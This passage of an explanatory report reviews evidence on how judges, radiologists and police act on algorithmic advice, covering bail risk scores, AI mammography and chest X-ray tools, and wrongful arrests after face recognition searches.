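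These descriptions of the two groups of judges are less precise than the 90–10 split suggests. The estimates for individual judges were too noisy to identify the best 10%, so Angelova and colleagues put a judge in the better group unless there was at least a 90% chance that the judge did worse than the tool. Some judges in the better group probably also did worse than the tool.

### What a recommendation does by itself

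Courts usually introduce scores that estimate a defendant's risk together with recommendations for how to act on them, but Kentucky introduced the scores first. Its judges already had access to each defendant's risk level (low, moderate or high) when a June 2011 policy recommended that they not set money bail for people at low or moderate risk. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used this change to isolate the effect of the recommendation.

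The most direct comparison is between defendants just below and just above the line separating moderate from high risk. Their records were almost the same, but after June 2011 only those below the line got a lenient recommendation. The label "high" also started at that line and could have influenced judges on its own. Because the label was already in use before June 2011, Albright measured the jump in lenient decisions at the line in both periods and subtracted the earlier jump from the later one. This left an increase of about 40% in decisions without money bail.

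Part of that increase could come from the risk levels, because the new policy also required judges to consider them and some had been ignoring them. Albright checked the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changed but the recommendation didn't. The jumps there suggested that judges had already used the levels in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the other 20% or so, the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40% in cases near the line. If judges had previously released half of these people without money bail, they would now release 65 to 70%.

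Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors. Judges can see without a tool that such people are low-risk, so the prediction is very unlikely to have changed their view of the risk.

Albright argues that the recommendation reduces the blame a judge faces for a mistake. The public may blame a judge who releases somebody who then commits a crime, but if the judge was following an official recommendation, some of the blame goes to whoever designed it. The Kentucky results fit this account and are hard to reconcile with the idea that tools only improve predictions. But they don't establish that blame was the reason, since judges may also have followed the recommendation because the state had made its wishes clear, or because going along with a default takes less effort.

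By the same reasoning, a recommendation to detain should make release riskier for the judge. In the mid-Atlantic city, release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points where the tool's advice switched from release to detain. But the displayed score also rose from 5 to 6 at that point, so the effect of the advice can't be separated from the effect of the score.

Other official advice has had similar effects. Albright cites a 2012 study of sentencing guidelines, which found that arithmetic mistakes had made some recommendations too high or too low and that these mistakes affected the sentences. A 2024 study found that US immigration authorities released half as many people after their tool stopped recommending release, although the tool's risk predictions changed at the same time.

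### Effects that faded

Albright measured a response to a new policy, and such responses may not last. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) examined Kentucky's changes as a whole and found that judges gradually returned towards their old habits over the following years. The number of people released before trial rose only slightly, because changing the type of bail does not always change who gets released.

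In a large Texas county, the effect disappeared much sooner. Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025), in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, compared cases just before and just after the county introduced risk scores overnight. Bonds that required no money rose by 6.5% and pretrial detention fell by 8.5%, but neither change lasted beyond two months. Violent crime before trial did not increase, but there were some signs that nonviolent crime did.

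Virginia introduced a tool in 2003 to help judges decide which convicted people could avoid prison. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, a 2024 study by Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that its influence on sentences also declined over time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find this reassuring about automation bias, since judges seem to rely on tools less as they get used to them. The decline suggests that judges don't obey the tool blindly, but they may also be following less of its good advice.

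A lasting change in a court's numbers may also have little to do with the tool. Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, switched to the PSA in 2014 as part of a wider reform. MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* found less use of cash bail and more people released, with no increase in missed court dates or new charges. Fewer cases ended in guilty pleas, perhaps because people who had been released no longer needed to plead guilty to get out. But most of the change in release conditions happened before anybody had completed the PSA report. Judges' access to the scores could therefore explain at most a small part of that change, though someone making a simple before-and-after comparison would have attributed all of it to the PSA.

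The older research generally has this weakness. A 2019 meta-analysis of 22 studies, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review, found that courts and agencies locked up fewer people after adopting risk tools, and that reoffending fell slightly. More than half of those studies were at serious risk of bias.

### New York's judges and release recommendations

*Algorithm Helps New York Decide Who Goes Free Before Trial* reports that New York City introduced a new tool in late 2019, after five years of work that cost $2.7 million. The tool predicts only whether people will come back to court, the only risk included in the state's statute. Most people come back, so it usually recommends release.

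Judges have often disagreed with the tool's recommendations. In the last three months of 2020, the tool recommended release without bail or supervision for 74% of people accused of violent felonies, according to New York Focus' *Death at Rikers* (2021). Judges released only 26% of these defendants without conditions and another 16% with supervision, according to *Crisis at Rikers*, Gothamist's version of the same report.

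*What's Happening in Pretrial Justice?* (Shang, 2025) summarizes a study by the Data Collaborative for Justice, a research group, which found that the gap persisted from 2021 to 2023. The tool recommended release without conditions in 88% of all cases. The table shows how often judges agreed with that recommendation.

| Cases in which the tool recommended release without conditions | Judge agreed |
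|---|---|
| Nonviolent felony | 51% |
| Violent felony | 30% |
| Violent felony, white defendant | 43% |
| Violent felony, Hispanic defendant | 32% |
| Violent felony, Black defendant | 26% |

These overrides are all harsher than the recommendation, whereas the Wisconsin commissioner's were mostly more lenient. The tools' thresholds probably explain much of the difference. New York's tool recommends release for nearly nine people in ten, so judges who depart from it can usually only be harsher. Dane County's strict table left more room for leniency. New York's judges may also be considering the danger of a new violent crime, which the tool doesn't predict and the statute doesn't list.

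Politics may also have played a part. Early in 2020, judges' decisions under the state's new bail law helped cause a sharp fall in the jail population. New York Focus links the later reversal to a rise in shootings and a campaign against the law by tabloids and law enforcement. If so, judges became harsher while the tool's assessments of defendants stayed much the same, as one would expect from Albright's argument about blame.

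Judges in Virginia may similarly resist the state's pretrial tool. *An assessment of racial disparities in pretrial decision-making using misclassification models* (2023) estimated that judges decided correctly for about 85% of defendants with a recommendation to detain, but for only 55% of those with a recommendation to release. The estimates come from a statistical model that had to infer how detained people would have behaved if released.

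### Race

The New York tool recommended release about equally often for every racial group, so the gap in the table arose when judges decided whether to follow it. This doesn't prove that judges treated similar people differently, because "violent felony" covers a wide range of charges and the groups may have faced different ones. But earlier evidence makes it less likely that differences between the groups' cases explain the whole gap. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) used the near-random assignment of cases to judges to estimate average misconduct risk among white and Black defendants in the city. It found that about two-thirds of the difference in release rates came from judges treating defendants with the same risk differently by race.

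In Virginia's sentencing data, judges were more lenient than the tool advised with some defendants, depending on their age, employment and marital status. Black defendants tended to get longer sentences than the advice implied.

Overrides don't always widen racial gaps. In the mid-Atlantic city, about a third of the judges produced smaller gaps between white and non-white defendants of equal risk than the tool would have. The judges who predicted best also tended to be fairer. In Mecklenburg County, MDRC found that the PSA had no effect on racial disparities, although it rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than other defendants.

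### The reasons judges give

Angelova and colleagues asked the judges in their study to rate how much each of 19 factors mattered in deciding whether to set cash bail, and 28 judges answered. Better and weaker judges gave similar ratings to the facts that the tool already uses. The better judges were more likely to give weight to mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford, and the weaker judges to race and other demographic facts. These answers match what the researchers found in the records, but with only 28 judges, the differences are rough estimates.

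Judges' explanations are generally a poor guide to their decisions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 1975 study in which judges said they considered many factors when setting bail, including employment and local ties, but seemed to follow the prosecutor's recommendation almost exclusively. A 2003 study of two British courts found that a simple rule fitted bail decisions best. The judges who jailed more people after a shocking case would probably not have listed that case among their reasons.

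Some overrides begin with a pretrial services officer rather than the judge. In the mid-Atlantic city, officers recommended departing from the tool in about 8% of cases, nearly always in favour of detention. Their most common reason was that the person seemed to pose a threat to the community.

### Why the Wisconsin trial points the other way

Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the Wisconsin commissioner did at least as well as the tool, while Angelova and colleagues found that 90% of judges did worse. These findings mostly do not conflict, because the two studies made different comparisons.

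The Wisconsin analysis evaluated the tool's recommendations without adjusting them, and the tool did worse than the judges largely because its decision table was strict. Angelova and colleagues set the tool's release rate to match each judge's, so strictness could not count against it. When the number of releases is fixed, detaining someone who is likely to offend allows someone else to be released. Better ranking therefore means that fewer released people offend and fewer people are detained who would not have offended. A tool can rank defendants better than a judge does and still give worse advice if the people who wrote its decision table set the threshold in the wrong place.

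The tools and the hearings also differed. Scores predicted missed court dates poorly in Dane County. The mid-Atlantic city had built its tool from local cases and updated it several times. The Dane County commissioner heard from lawyers on both sides, while the mid-Atlantic judges usually decided from the printed report and so had less chance to learn something the tool had missed.

The two studies also treat cash bail differently. In the Wisconsin study, setting cash bail counted as detaining the defendant, whether or not they paid. Angelova and colleagues counted defendants who paid as released and those who couldn't as detained. Over a third of the released defendants in their data had money conditions, so part of what looks like poor prediction by judges is the result of which defendants had money. That is a fair criticism of cash bail, but not necessarily of judges' ability to assess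 risk.

The Wisconsin result relies on random assignment and needs fewer assumptions than the mid-Atlantic one. Without assuming near-random assignment and extrapolating, the mid-Atlantic data would be consistent with anywhere from 0% to 98% of the judges doing worse than the tool. In a more cautious analysis that extrapolated only as far as the most lenient judge, Angelova and colleagues still found that at least 87% did worse. Their evidence covers 62 judges, whereas the Wisconsin study covers one, who could easily have belonged to the better-performing tenth.

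On balance, the records give good reason to think that a well-built score ranks defendants by risk better than most judges do. They give much less reason to automate bail, because someone would still have to choose the threshold, and in Dane County that choice alone made the tool worse than the commissioner.

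## What hospital records and fieldwork show about radiologists and AI

American radiologists began using software to check mammograms in the late 1990s, long before most bail courts had risk scores. The first generation of this software did well in early tests but brought no clear benefit in ordinary practice. Records show better results with current tools, but in most of them nobody assigned the software at random, and the women whose mammograms were read with it differed from the other women in ways that affect the comparison.

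### The first generation

US regulators approved the first computer-aided detection (CAD) program for mammography in 1998. Radiologists read the images, then looked again with the program's marks switched on. In *Screening Mammography with Computer-aided Detection* (2001), Freer and Ulissey reported on 12,860 mammograms read this way at one practice. The radiologists found 41 cancers unaided and 8 more after seeing the marks, an increase of 20%. Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans, paid extra for CAD. By 2008, radiologists were using it on about three-quarters of the screening mammograms Medicare covered.

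*Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton et al., 2007) covers 429,345 mammograms from 43 centres in three states. Seven of the centres adopted computer-aided detection (CAD) between 1998 and 2002. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman et al., 2015) covers mammograms that 271 radiologists read between 2003 and 2009, and compares about 496,000 read with CAD to 130,000 read without it.

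| | Fenton: before CAD | Fenton: with CAD | Lehman: without CAD | Lehman: with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 exams | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

The rise in sensitivity at Fenton's centres could have been due to chance, but the rise in false alarms was not. Radiologists called back about 30 more healthy women per 1,000, and biopsies rose by a fifth. In Lehman's later data, computer-aided detection (CAD) no longer increased false alarms, but it still brought no gain. The 107 radiologists who read some exams with CAD and some without had lower sensitivity with it.

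One explanation is the number of false marks. Early programs made roughly two per exam, so a radiologist reading 1,000 exams would dismiss about 2,000 marks to find the few that marked a cancer. People who dismiss that many marks probably stop checking them closely. Another explanation is that some radiologists searched less carefully when they knew the marks were coming. That would also inflate the benefit measured in tests like Freer and Ulissey's, where radiologists did the "unaided" reading minutes before the aided one. Neither record study assigned CAD at random, so the centres that bought it may have differed from the rest.

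Current software is much more accurate than CAD was, so CAD's failure doesn't mean today's tools will fail. But it shows that a benefit found in a careful test can disappear in a busy clinic.

### Germany's PRAIM study and the choice of cases

The largest study of current software in routine screening is PRAIM, which Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) report in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. Some of the paper's authors work for Vara, which makes the software. The study covered 461,818 women at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two of the 119 participating radiologists read each exam.

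The software tagged more than half of all exams "normal" in the radiologists' worklist. It also had a "safety net", an alert that appeared only after a radiologist had cleared an exam that the software rated highly suspicious. The alert marked the suspicious area, and the radiologist could accept or reject the alert.

Radiologists chose for each exam whether to use the AI viewer or their usual one, and they could see the "normal" tag before they chose. Some read all the tagged exams in the AI viewer and then switched programs for the rest, partly because the AI viewer lacked a zoom function they wanted for difficult images. The exams read without AI therefore contained more cancer from the start.

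An invented example shows how much damage this can do. Suppose the software tags 6,000 of 10,000 women's exams as normal, and none of those 6,000 women has cancer. Of the other 4,000 women, 60 have cancer, and the radiologists would find all 60 with or without AI.

| | Read with AI | Read without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tagged normal | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| Not tagged | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Cancers found | 15 | 45 |
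| Cancers per 1,000 exams | 3 | 9 |

AI appears to cut cancer detection by two-thirds, although it made no difference to anybody.

Eisemann and colleagues had to abandon their original analysis and correct for this with overlap weighting. They estimated p, the chance that a particular set of radiologists would use AI for an exam with a particular tag. An exam read with AI counts as 1 − p exams, and one read without AI counts as p. In the example, p is 2/3 for tagged exams and 1/4 for the others. Using p = 1/4, the 15 cancers found with AI count as 15 × 3/4 = 11.25, and the 45 found without it count as 45 × 1/4 = 11.25. The weighted numbers of exams are equal too, so the false difference disappears.

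In the real data the correction changed the picture a great deal:

| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, uncorrected | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, corrected | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, uncorrected | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, corrected | 37.4 | 38.3 |

After statistical correction, radiologists found 17.6% more cancers with AI (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%) and recalled about as many women as without it. Before correction, the same records show 16% more recalls with AI, so the finding that AI did not increase false alarms depends heavily on the statistical model. The model's results held when the researchers added age, breast density and other facts, but it could not correct for anything missing from the records. For instance, if a radiologist noticed a suspicious shadow and switched to the other viewer because of it, any cancer found would count for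 the group without AI, which would make AI look worse than it is.

More than half of the extra cancers were confined to the milk ducts, so some of the increase may be overdiagnosis. The increase in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, was not statistically significant.

### Denmark before and after

Denmark's Capital Region began using AI across its whole breast screening programme on November 18, 2021, so radiologists could not choose which cases to use it on. Since then, one radiologist has read each exam with a low AI score, and two have read each of the others, aided by the software's marks. *Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening* (2024), by Lauritzen, Lillholm and colleagues, compares 60,751 women screened in the year or so before the change with 58,246 screened after it. The number of cancers found rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 women screened,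 recalls fell from 3.09% to 2.46%, and radiologists' reading workload fell by a third.

Both improvements have other possible explanations. The typical gap between screens had grown by 18%, from 845 to 993 days, which gave cancers more time to develop. The detection rate also rose by 18%. If the number of detectable cancers rises in proportion to the time between screens, the longer gap could explain the whole increase.

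Slides by the programme's head, *Experience with introduction of AI in Breast Cancer Screening* (Vejborg, 2026), contain some evidence against this. Among women who had waited between 2.33 and 2.66 years, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 before AI and 9.6 with it. But in the AI period, the detection rate was lowest among the women who had waited longest, which suggests that the groups differed in more than waiting time. For example, the programme had given priority to women with a history of breast cancer.

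Vejborg's slides also show that the recall rate was 2.5% in the previous screening round. It rose to 3.09% just before the switch, so the fall to 2.46% afterwards may be largely a return to normal.

A larger before-and-after study, also led by Lauritzen and apparently from the same programme, followed 270,974 women for interval cancers. Sensitivity rose from 69.7% to 73.3%. Interval cancers fell from 30.3% to 26.7% of all cancers, but this is the same result stated the other way round, since the two percentages add up to 100. The share can fall simply because screening finds more. With detection rates of 6.5 and 7.8 per 1,000, the number of interval cancers works out at

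6.5 × 30.3/69.7 = 2.8 per 1,000 before AI

7.8 × 26.7/73.3 = 2.8 per 1,000 with AI.

Radiologists found more cancers at screening, but about as many women as before developed cancer between screens. It is similarly unclear where the extra cancers in the randomized MASAI trial came from.

### How often radiologists reject a flag

GEMINI, an evaluation in the Grampian region of Scotland, gives the most detailed account of why people reject the AI's advice. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) report that 10,889 women had standard double reading while an AI assessed their exams without the radiologists seeing its results. The hospital showed the AI's opinion only when it favoured recall and the radiologists had decided against it. Two or three people then looked at the exam again.

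| | PRAIM | GEMINI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all exams the software flagged | 1.5% | 14.6% |
| Flags shown after a reader, or the whole panel, had cleared the exam | 2,233 | 1,345 |
| Flags rejected | 1,156 (52%) | 1,290 (96%) |
| Women recalled after an accepted flag | 541 | 55 |
| Cancers found | 204 | 11 |
| Cancers per 100 flags shown | 9 | 0.8 |

The Scottish reviewers rejected almost all of the software's flags, but this is weak evidence of stubbornness, because their software flagged about ten times the share of exams that the German software did and each flag was far less likely to be correct. Rejection rates here depend on the threshold for flagging an exam, just as judges' override rates depended on the thresholds used in New York and Wisconsin.

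In just over half of the Scottish rejections, the reviewers saw no notable change from the woman's earlier mammograms. In another 30% the marked area looked benign, and in 7% it was a calcified blood vessel. Nearly two-thirds of the reviews took 30 seconds or less. Four of the 11 cancers had already been through a joint discussion before the software flagged them, so somebody had raised a concern and colleagues had dismissed it.

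De Vries and colleagues also estimate that using AI more fully could cut reading workload by up to 31% while finding 10% more cancers. The workload estimate comes from a simulation in which AI replaces the second reader whenever the AI and the first reader agree that a woman is healthy. The simulation assumes that readers would behave as they did before.

Earlier images also help when radiologists overrule a low-risk score. The Danish radiologists recalled 215 women whose mammograms the software had scored as low-risk, and 14 of them had cancer. According to Vejborg, all 14 cancers were new or had changed since the last exam, which the software had no access to. In PRAIM, radiologists recalled 1,905 women in the AI group despite a "normal" tag, and only 20 had cancer. The German software used earlier images when they were available, which may be one reason its users gained less by overruling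 it.

### The flags that people dismissed

None of these studies has established how many of the women whose alerts radiologists dismissed had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues plan to follow the 1,156 rejected alerts for two to three years, and the Scottish women's next screening round will take three years. Until then, we won't know whether a rejected alert spared a woman a needless biopsy or missed a cancer.

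Sweden's ScreenTrustCAD study gives a reason to worry. A flag from either radiologist or from the software sent the exam to a joint discussion. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports what happened next:

| Who flagged the exam | Recalled | Cancer among those recalled |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% |
| AI only | 4.6% | 22% |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% |

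For every 100 exams that only a radiologist had flagged, the radiologists recalled 14 women after discussion and found 0.5 cancers. For every 100 that only the AI had flagged, they recalled about 5 and found 1. They seem to have given a colleague's suspicion too much weight, at least compared with the software's. They may still have been right to dismiss most of the AI's flags. The cancer rate among the few women they recalled was high partly because they chose the most convincing cases, so it is weak evidence about the 95% they dismissed. The researchers also point out that cancers flagged only by AI may be harder for a person to see.

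*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) reports that a Google system flagged a quarter of the interval cancers in old mammograms from 115,973 British exams. A hospital using the system would catch those cancers at screening only if its radiologists believed the flags. When researchers ran the system live at 12 sites, they had to set a new threshold because the incoming images differed from the old ones.

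An AI tool can also give a scan a high score without locating the cancer. In *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* (2026), a study of women with earlier breast surgery or biopsy clips, 18 women were diagnosed with cancer after a negative screen. The tool had given 10 of them an intermediate or elevated score but had marked the cancer in only 3. In the other 7, a radiologist who followed the mark would have looked in the wrong place.

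Reviews differ on AI's average effect on cancer detection. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* combined five non-randomized studies, including PRAIM and the first Danish comparison, and found that screening with AI detected 22% more cancers. Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, pooled 13 studies covering about a million exams and found no change in detection or recalls. Their review included studies of old mammograms, where a cancer that only the software flagged can be impossible to confirm because nobody recalled the woman. That may explain part of the gap, though the before-and-after studies have biases that overstate detection with AI.

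### Chest X-rays

Disagreement is more common on chest X-rays, where software checks for many conditions at once. In *Navigating the Spectrum*, Kromrey, Steiner and colleagues (2024) ran commercial software on the X-rays of 1,506 patients at a German university hospital, taken between January and August 2023. They compared four findings: fractures, pneumonia, lung nodules and fluid around the lung. The software alone marked 1,116 findings, 1.7 times the 671 reported by radiologists using AI.

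Here, "radiologists using AI" refers to reports that doctors wrote without AI and that were later compared with the software's findings. When a report and the software disagreed, two chest specialists reviewed the case, knowing what the software had found, and their verdict replaced the report. Nobody reviewed the cases where the report and the software agreed, so any mistakes they shared stayed in the data.

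| | Software's findings compared with radiologists' | Software's findings that the radiologists rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nodules | 3.0 times as many | 70% |
| Fractures | 2.8 times as many | 69% |
| Pneumonia | 2.4 times as many | 61% |
| Fluid around the lung | 0.6 times as many | – |

The software flagged nipple shadows as nodules and the edges of the shoulder joint as fractures. It missed small amounts of fluid, which show up best from the side, because it used only the front view. So the specialists often had good reasons for rejecting its findings, but there was no CT scan or follow-up to confirm whether they were right.

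The simple agreement rate makes the two look closer than they were. They agreed on fractures in 86.5% of patients, but most patients have no fracture, and two readers who marked fractures at random, as often as these two did, would have agreed in 77.7%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the readers achieved:

kappa = (0.865 − 0.777) / (1 − 0.777) = 0.39.

For fluid, kappa was 0.63, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. These figures describe one early version of one product, and a newer one may raise fewer false alarms.

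### Watching radiologists at work

Hospital records can show that a radiologist rejected an AI flag, but they rarely show how the radiologist reached that decision. For *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) did fieldwork in three departments of a large US hospital where radiologists used AI to look for breast cancer or lung cancer, or to estimate children's bone age.

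In all three departments, the AI tools made radiologists less certain. The tools' results often differed from the radiologist's first opinion and came without explanations. Only the lung specialists regularly used those results in their final judgments. When the software disagreed with them, they went back to the images and tried to work out what might have led to its result, a practice the researchers call interrogation. Radiologists in the other two departments did not do this, and the software contributed little to their thinking even though it was part of every case.

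This was one hospital, and its tools are now several years old, but it suggests why override rates are hard to interpret. A radiologist who studies a mark for two minutes and rejects it leaves the same record as one who dismisses it immediately. GEMINI's timings are useful because they record how long reviewers looked. Reviewers recalled fewer than 1% of the women whose exams they viewed for under 30 seconds and 31% of those whose exams they viewed for two to five minutes. Presumably they looked longer because they had seen something.

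Surveys show that AI use among radiologists has grown quickly. In a 2020 survey by the American College of Radiology, around 30% of US radiologists said they used AI. In *Impact of AI on radiology* (Zanardo, Visser and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the European Society of Radiology's members, 48% of 572 respondents said they used it, up from 20% in 2018. Only a small fraction of the society's members answered, and those interested in AI were probably more likely to respond. Neither survey can show how often users follow the software's output.

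### Does unaided skill decline?

A radiologist who works with AI every day might slowly get worse at reading scans without it. The closest evidence comes from colonoscopy rather than radiology. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced software to mark possible growths. In colonoscopies done without the software, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and 22.4% afterward.

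A drop this large is unlikely to arise by chance, with 795 procedures before and 648 after. It is less clear that lost skill caused it. In the later period, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of the patients they examined with the software, also below the earlier unaided rate. Either doctors lost enough skill to cancel out the software's help, or something else had changed, such as the patients or the clinics' workload. Sánchez treats the result as a reason for further research because it comes from a single before-and-after study.

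Endoscopy also requires different skills from radiology. An endoscopist steers a camera and has to notice a growth as it passes, while a radiologist can return to a still image. The closest evidence from mammography is Lehman's finding that the same radiologists detected a smaller share of cancers with CAD than without it. They could see the software's marks when they read with CAD, so they may have relied on it too much without losing any ability to read alone.

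## Police records, audits and wrongful arrests

Courts and hospitals often record what the software advised and what the judge or radiologist then decided, but police forces rarely do this for face searches. Most of the evidence on how police use these searches comes from lawsuits, inspections, journalists and the arrest figures that forces publish.

### A lead, not evidence

Police forces that use face searches commonly state the rule that a match is a lead, not evidence. The Kentucky Justice and Public Safety Cabinet's model policy treats a search result as an investigative lead that does not positively identify a person or establish probable cause. US police need probable cause to arrest somebody or get a warrant, meaning that the facts they know must make it fairly probable that the person committed the crime. A Kentucky League of Cities police policy (2025) contains the same rule.

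The reason for the rule is that a search can show only that two faces look alike. Something else has to connect the person to the crime. A typical US case goes through six steps, each of which gives somebody a chance to catch a mistake:

1. Image. An officer takes a still from a camera or phone, and should discard it if the face is too dark, blurred or turned away.
2. Search. The software returns a candidate list.
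3. Review. A reviewer or examiner compares the faces and passes on one candidate or none.
4. Investigation. An investigator looks for other evidence, such as fingerprints, phone records or an alibi.
5. Line-up. A witness looks at photographs of the suspect and several other people.
6. Warrant. A judge or magistrate reads the officer's sworn account and decides whether there is probable cause.

British searches start the same way. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, police forces search the Police National Database, which holds over 16.5 million facial records, and an operator checks the matches before an investigator gets them.

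Only the investigation adds information beyond facial resemblance. The software, the reviewer and the witness all judge how much two faces look alike, so all three can wrongly identify an innocent person who closely resembles the culprit.

### Robert Williams in Detroit

In October 2018, a man stole watches worth about $3,800 from a shop in Detroit. After a face recognition search, police arrested Robert Williams, who had nothing to do with the theft. His was the first publicly known wrongful arrest in the United States to follow such a search. Kashmir Hill described the case in *Wrongfully Accused by an Algorithm*, published in The New York Times in 2020.

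The checks failed from the first step. According to the *First Amended Complaint* (2023), which the American Civil Liberties Union filed for Williams, the image was grainy and badly lit, and the thief was not looking at the camera. The Michigan State Police still ran it against a database that included driver's licence photographs. An old licence photo of Williams ranked ninth in the results, but the examiner chose it and sent it to Detroit's detectives. Her report included a warning that the match was a lead, not probable cause.

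Detroit's police chief at the time, James Craig, said that the technology used by itself would misidentify people about 96% of the time. The ACLU quotes this as evidence that the software is unreliable. But nearly all the faces on a list of 100 belong to other people even when the search has found the right person, so the figure is not an error rate in the usual sense. It is better evidence of how much depends on the people who review the list.

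The investigation should have cleared Williams, who had posted a video online of himself driving home from work at about the time of the theft. Police did not ask where he had been until after they arrested him. Instead, a detective put his licence photo in a line-up of six and showed it to a security contractor for the shop, who had not been there during the theft and had only watched the recording. She picked Williams by comparing his photo with the same video that had been used for the software search.

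The last check before the arrest was a magistrate's review of the warrant request. Williams's lawyers argued that the detective had not told the magistrate how poor the image was, or that the witness had never seen the thief in person. In January 2020, police arrested Williams outside his home in front of his wife and daughters and held him for about 30 hours. During questioning, he held the still next to his own face, and the detectives could see that it showed somebody else. Prosecutors later dropped the case.

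Detroit settled the lawsuit in June 2024 for $300,000 and agreed to change its rules. Its police may no longer arrest anyone based on a face search alone, or on a line-up that follows directly from one. They must have independent evidence linking the person to the crime before they use a line-up. The city also agreed to train officers in the technology's weaknesses and to audit every case since 2017 in which police used a face search to get an arrest warrant. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

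### Why a line-up is weak confirmation

A line-up is supposed to test a suspicion based on other evidence. Police surround the suspect with "fillers", people who fit the witness's description, so that a witness with no real memory of the culprit will usually pick a filler or nobody. A face search undermines this test because it selects the suspect for looking like the culprit. An innocent suspect will then probably resemble the culprit more than any of the fillers do, and witnesses tend to pick the person who looks most like the culprit.

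Suppose that an investigator thinks a suspect is equally likely to be guilty or innocent, and that witnesses pick a guilty suspect 60% of the time. In an ordinary line-up, they might pick an innocent suspect 10% of the time. The chance that a suspect whom the witness picks is guilty is then

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1) = 86%.

If the suspect is a lookalike from a face search, witnesses might pick him 40% of the time even when he is innocent. The chance of guilt after a pick is then only

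0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4) = 60%.

These percentages are invented, but investigators do mistake the second case for the first. When they do, they count the resemblance twice, much as the American radiologists did with evidence from the same X-ray. A witness who has picked a photograph from the line-up may also come to remember that face as the culprit's, so a confident identification in court adds little evidence.

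Witnesses who met the culprit can make this mistake too. In 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking. A face search had produced an eight-year-old photograph of her, and the victim picked it from a line-up. The *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2024) supported her suit against the detective.

### Alain Vizcay Osorio in Kentucky

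The case of Alain Vizcay Osorio, a Nebraska resident, involved fewer steps. On August 30, 2024, a man tried to cash a fake check at a bank in Florence, Kentucky, and left when the teller refused. *Federal Judge Rules Detective Can Be Sued for Jailing Man* (Uniting Now, 2026) describes what happened next, based largely on Osorio's lawsuit.

Detective Ryan Kilmer ran a still from the bank's camera through face recognition software, which returned an old booking photo of Osorio and another man's Facebook profile. At least one of the two candidates had to be wrong, which should have been a warning. Kilmer settled on Osorio, for reasons not given in the lawsuit. According to the lawsuit, Osorio and the man at the bank had different haircuts, head shapes and features, and little in common except that both were Black men with facial hair.

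According to the lawsuit, Kilmer did nothing more to confirm the match. He could have asked Osorio's employer where Osorio was that day, or asked the teller, who had met the man. Osorio later proved that he had been at work in Nebraska. Having to get a warrant did not prevent the mistake either, because Kilmer wrote only that he had used "investigatory tools" and did not mention face recognition.

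Police arrested Osorio in Florida in January 2025 and took him to Kentucky, where he faced felony forgery charges. He spent 15 days in jail before his release on bond, and prosecutors dropped the charges that May. He sued Kilmer in January 2026 for false arrest and malicious prosecution.

In November 2026, Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the suit. He held that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). At this stage, he also denied Kilmer qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they violated a clearly established right. Meredith saw good reason to believe that Kilmer would not have got the warrant if he had fully explained how he identified Osorio.

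The Florence police already had a lead-only rule, so the ruling matters mainly because it gives the rule a legal consequence. An innocent person cannot collect damages just because police broke their department's policy, but may be able to if they violated a constitutional right. The ruling came at an early stage of the case, when a judge assumes that the plaintiff's account is true, and Kilmer denies wrongdoing. Other federal courts do not have to follow the ruling.

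### Facts that judges never saw

Kilmer's silence about the software was not unusual. In another case, police in Florida arrested a man named Dillon, whom they suspected of trying to entice a child out of a Jacksonville Beach McDonald's in 2023. He told them he had been more than 300 miles away, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*. He was later cleared, and he sued in June 2026.

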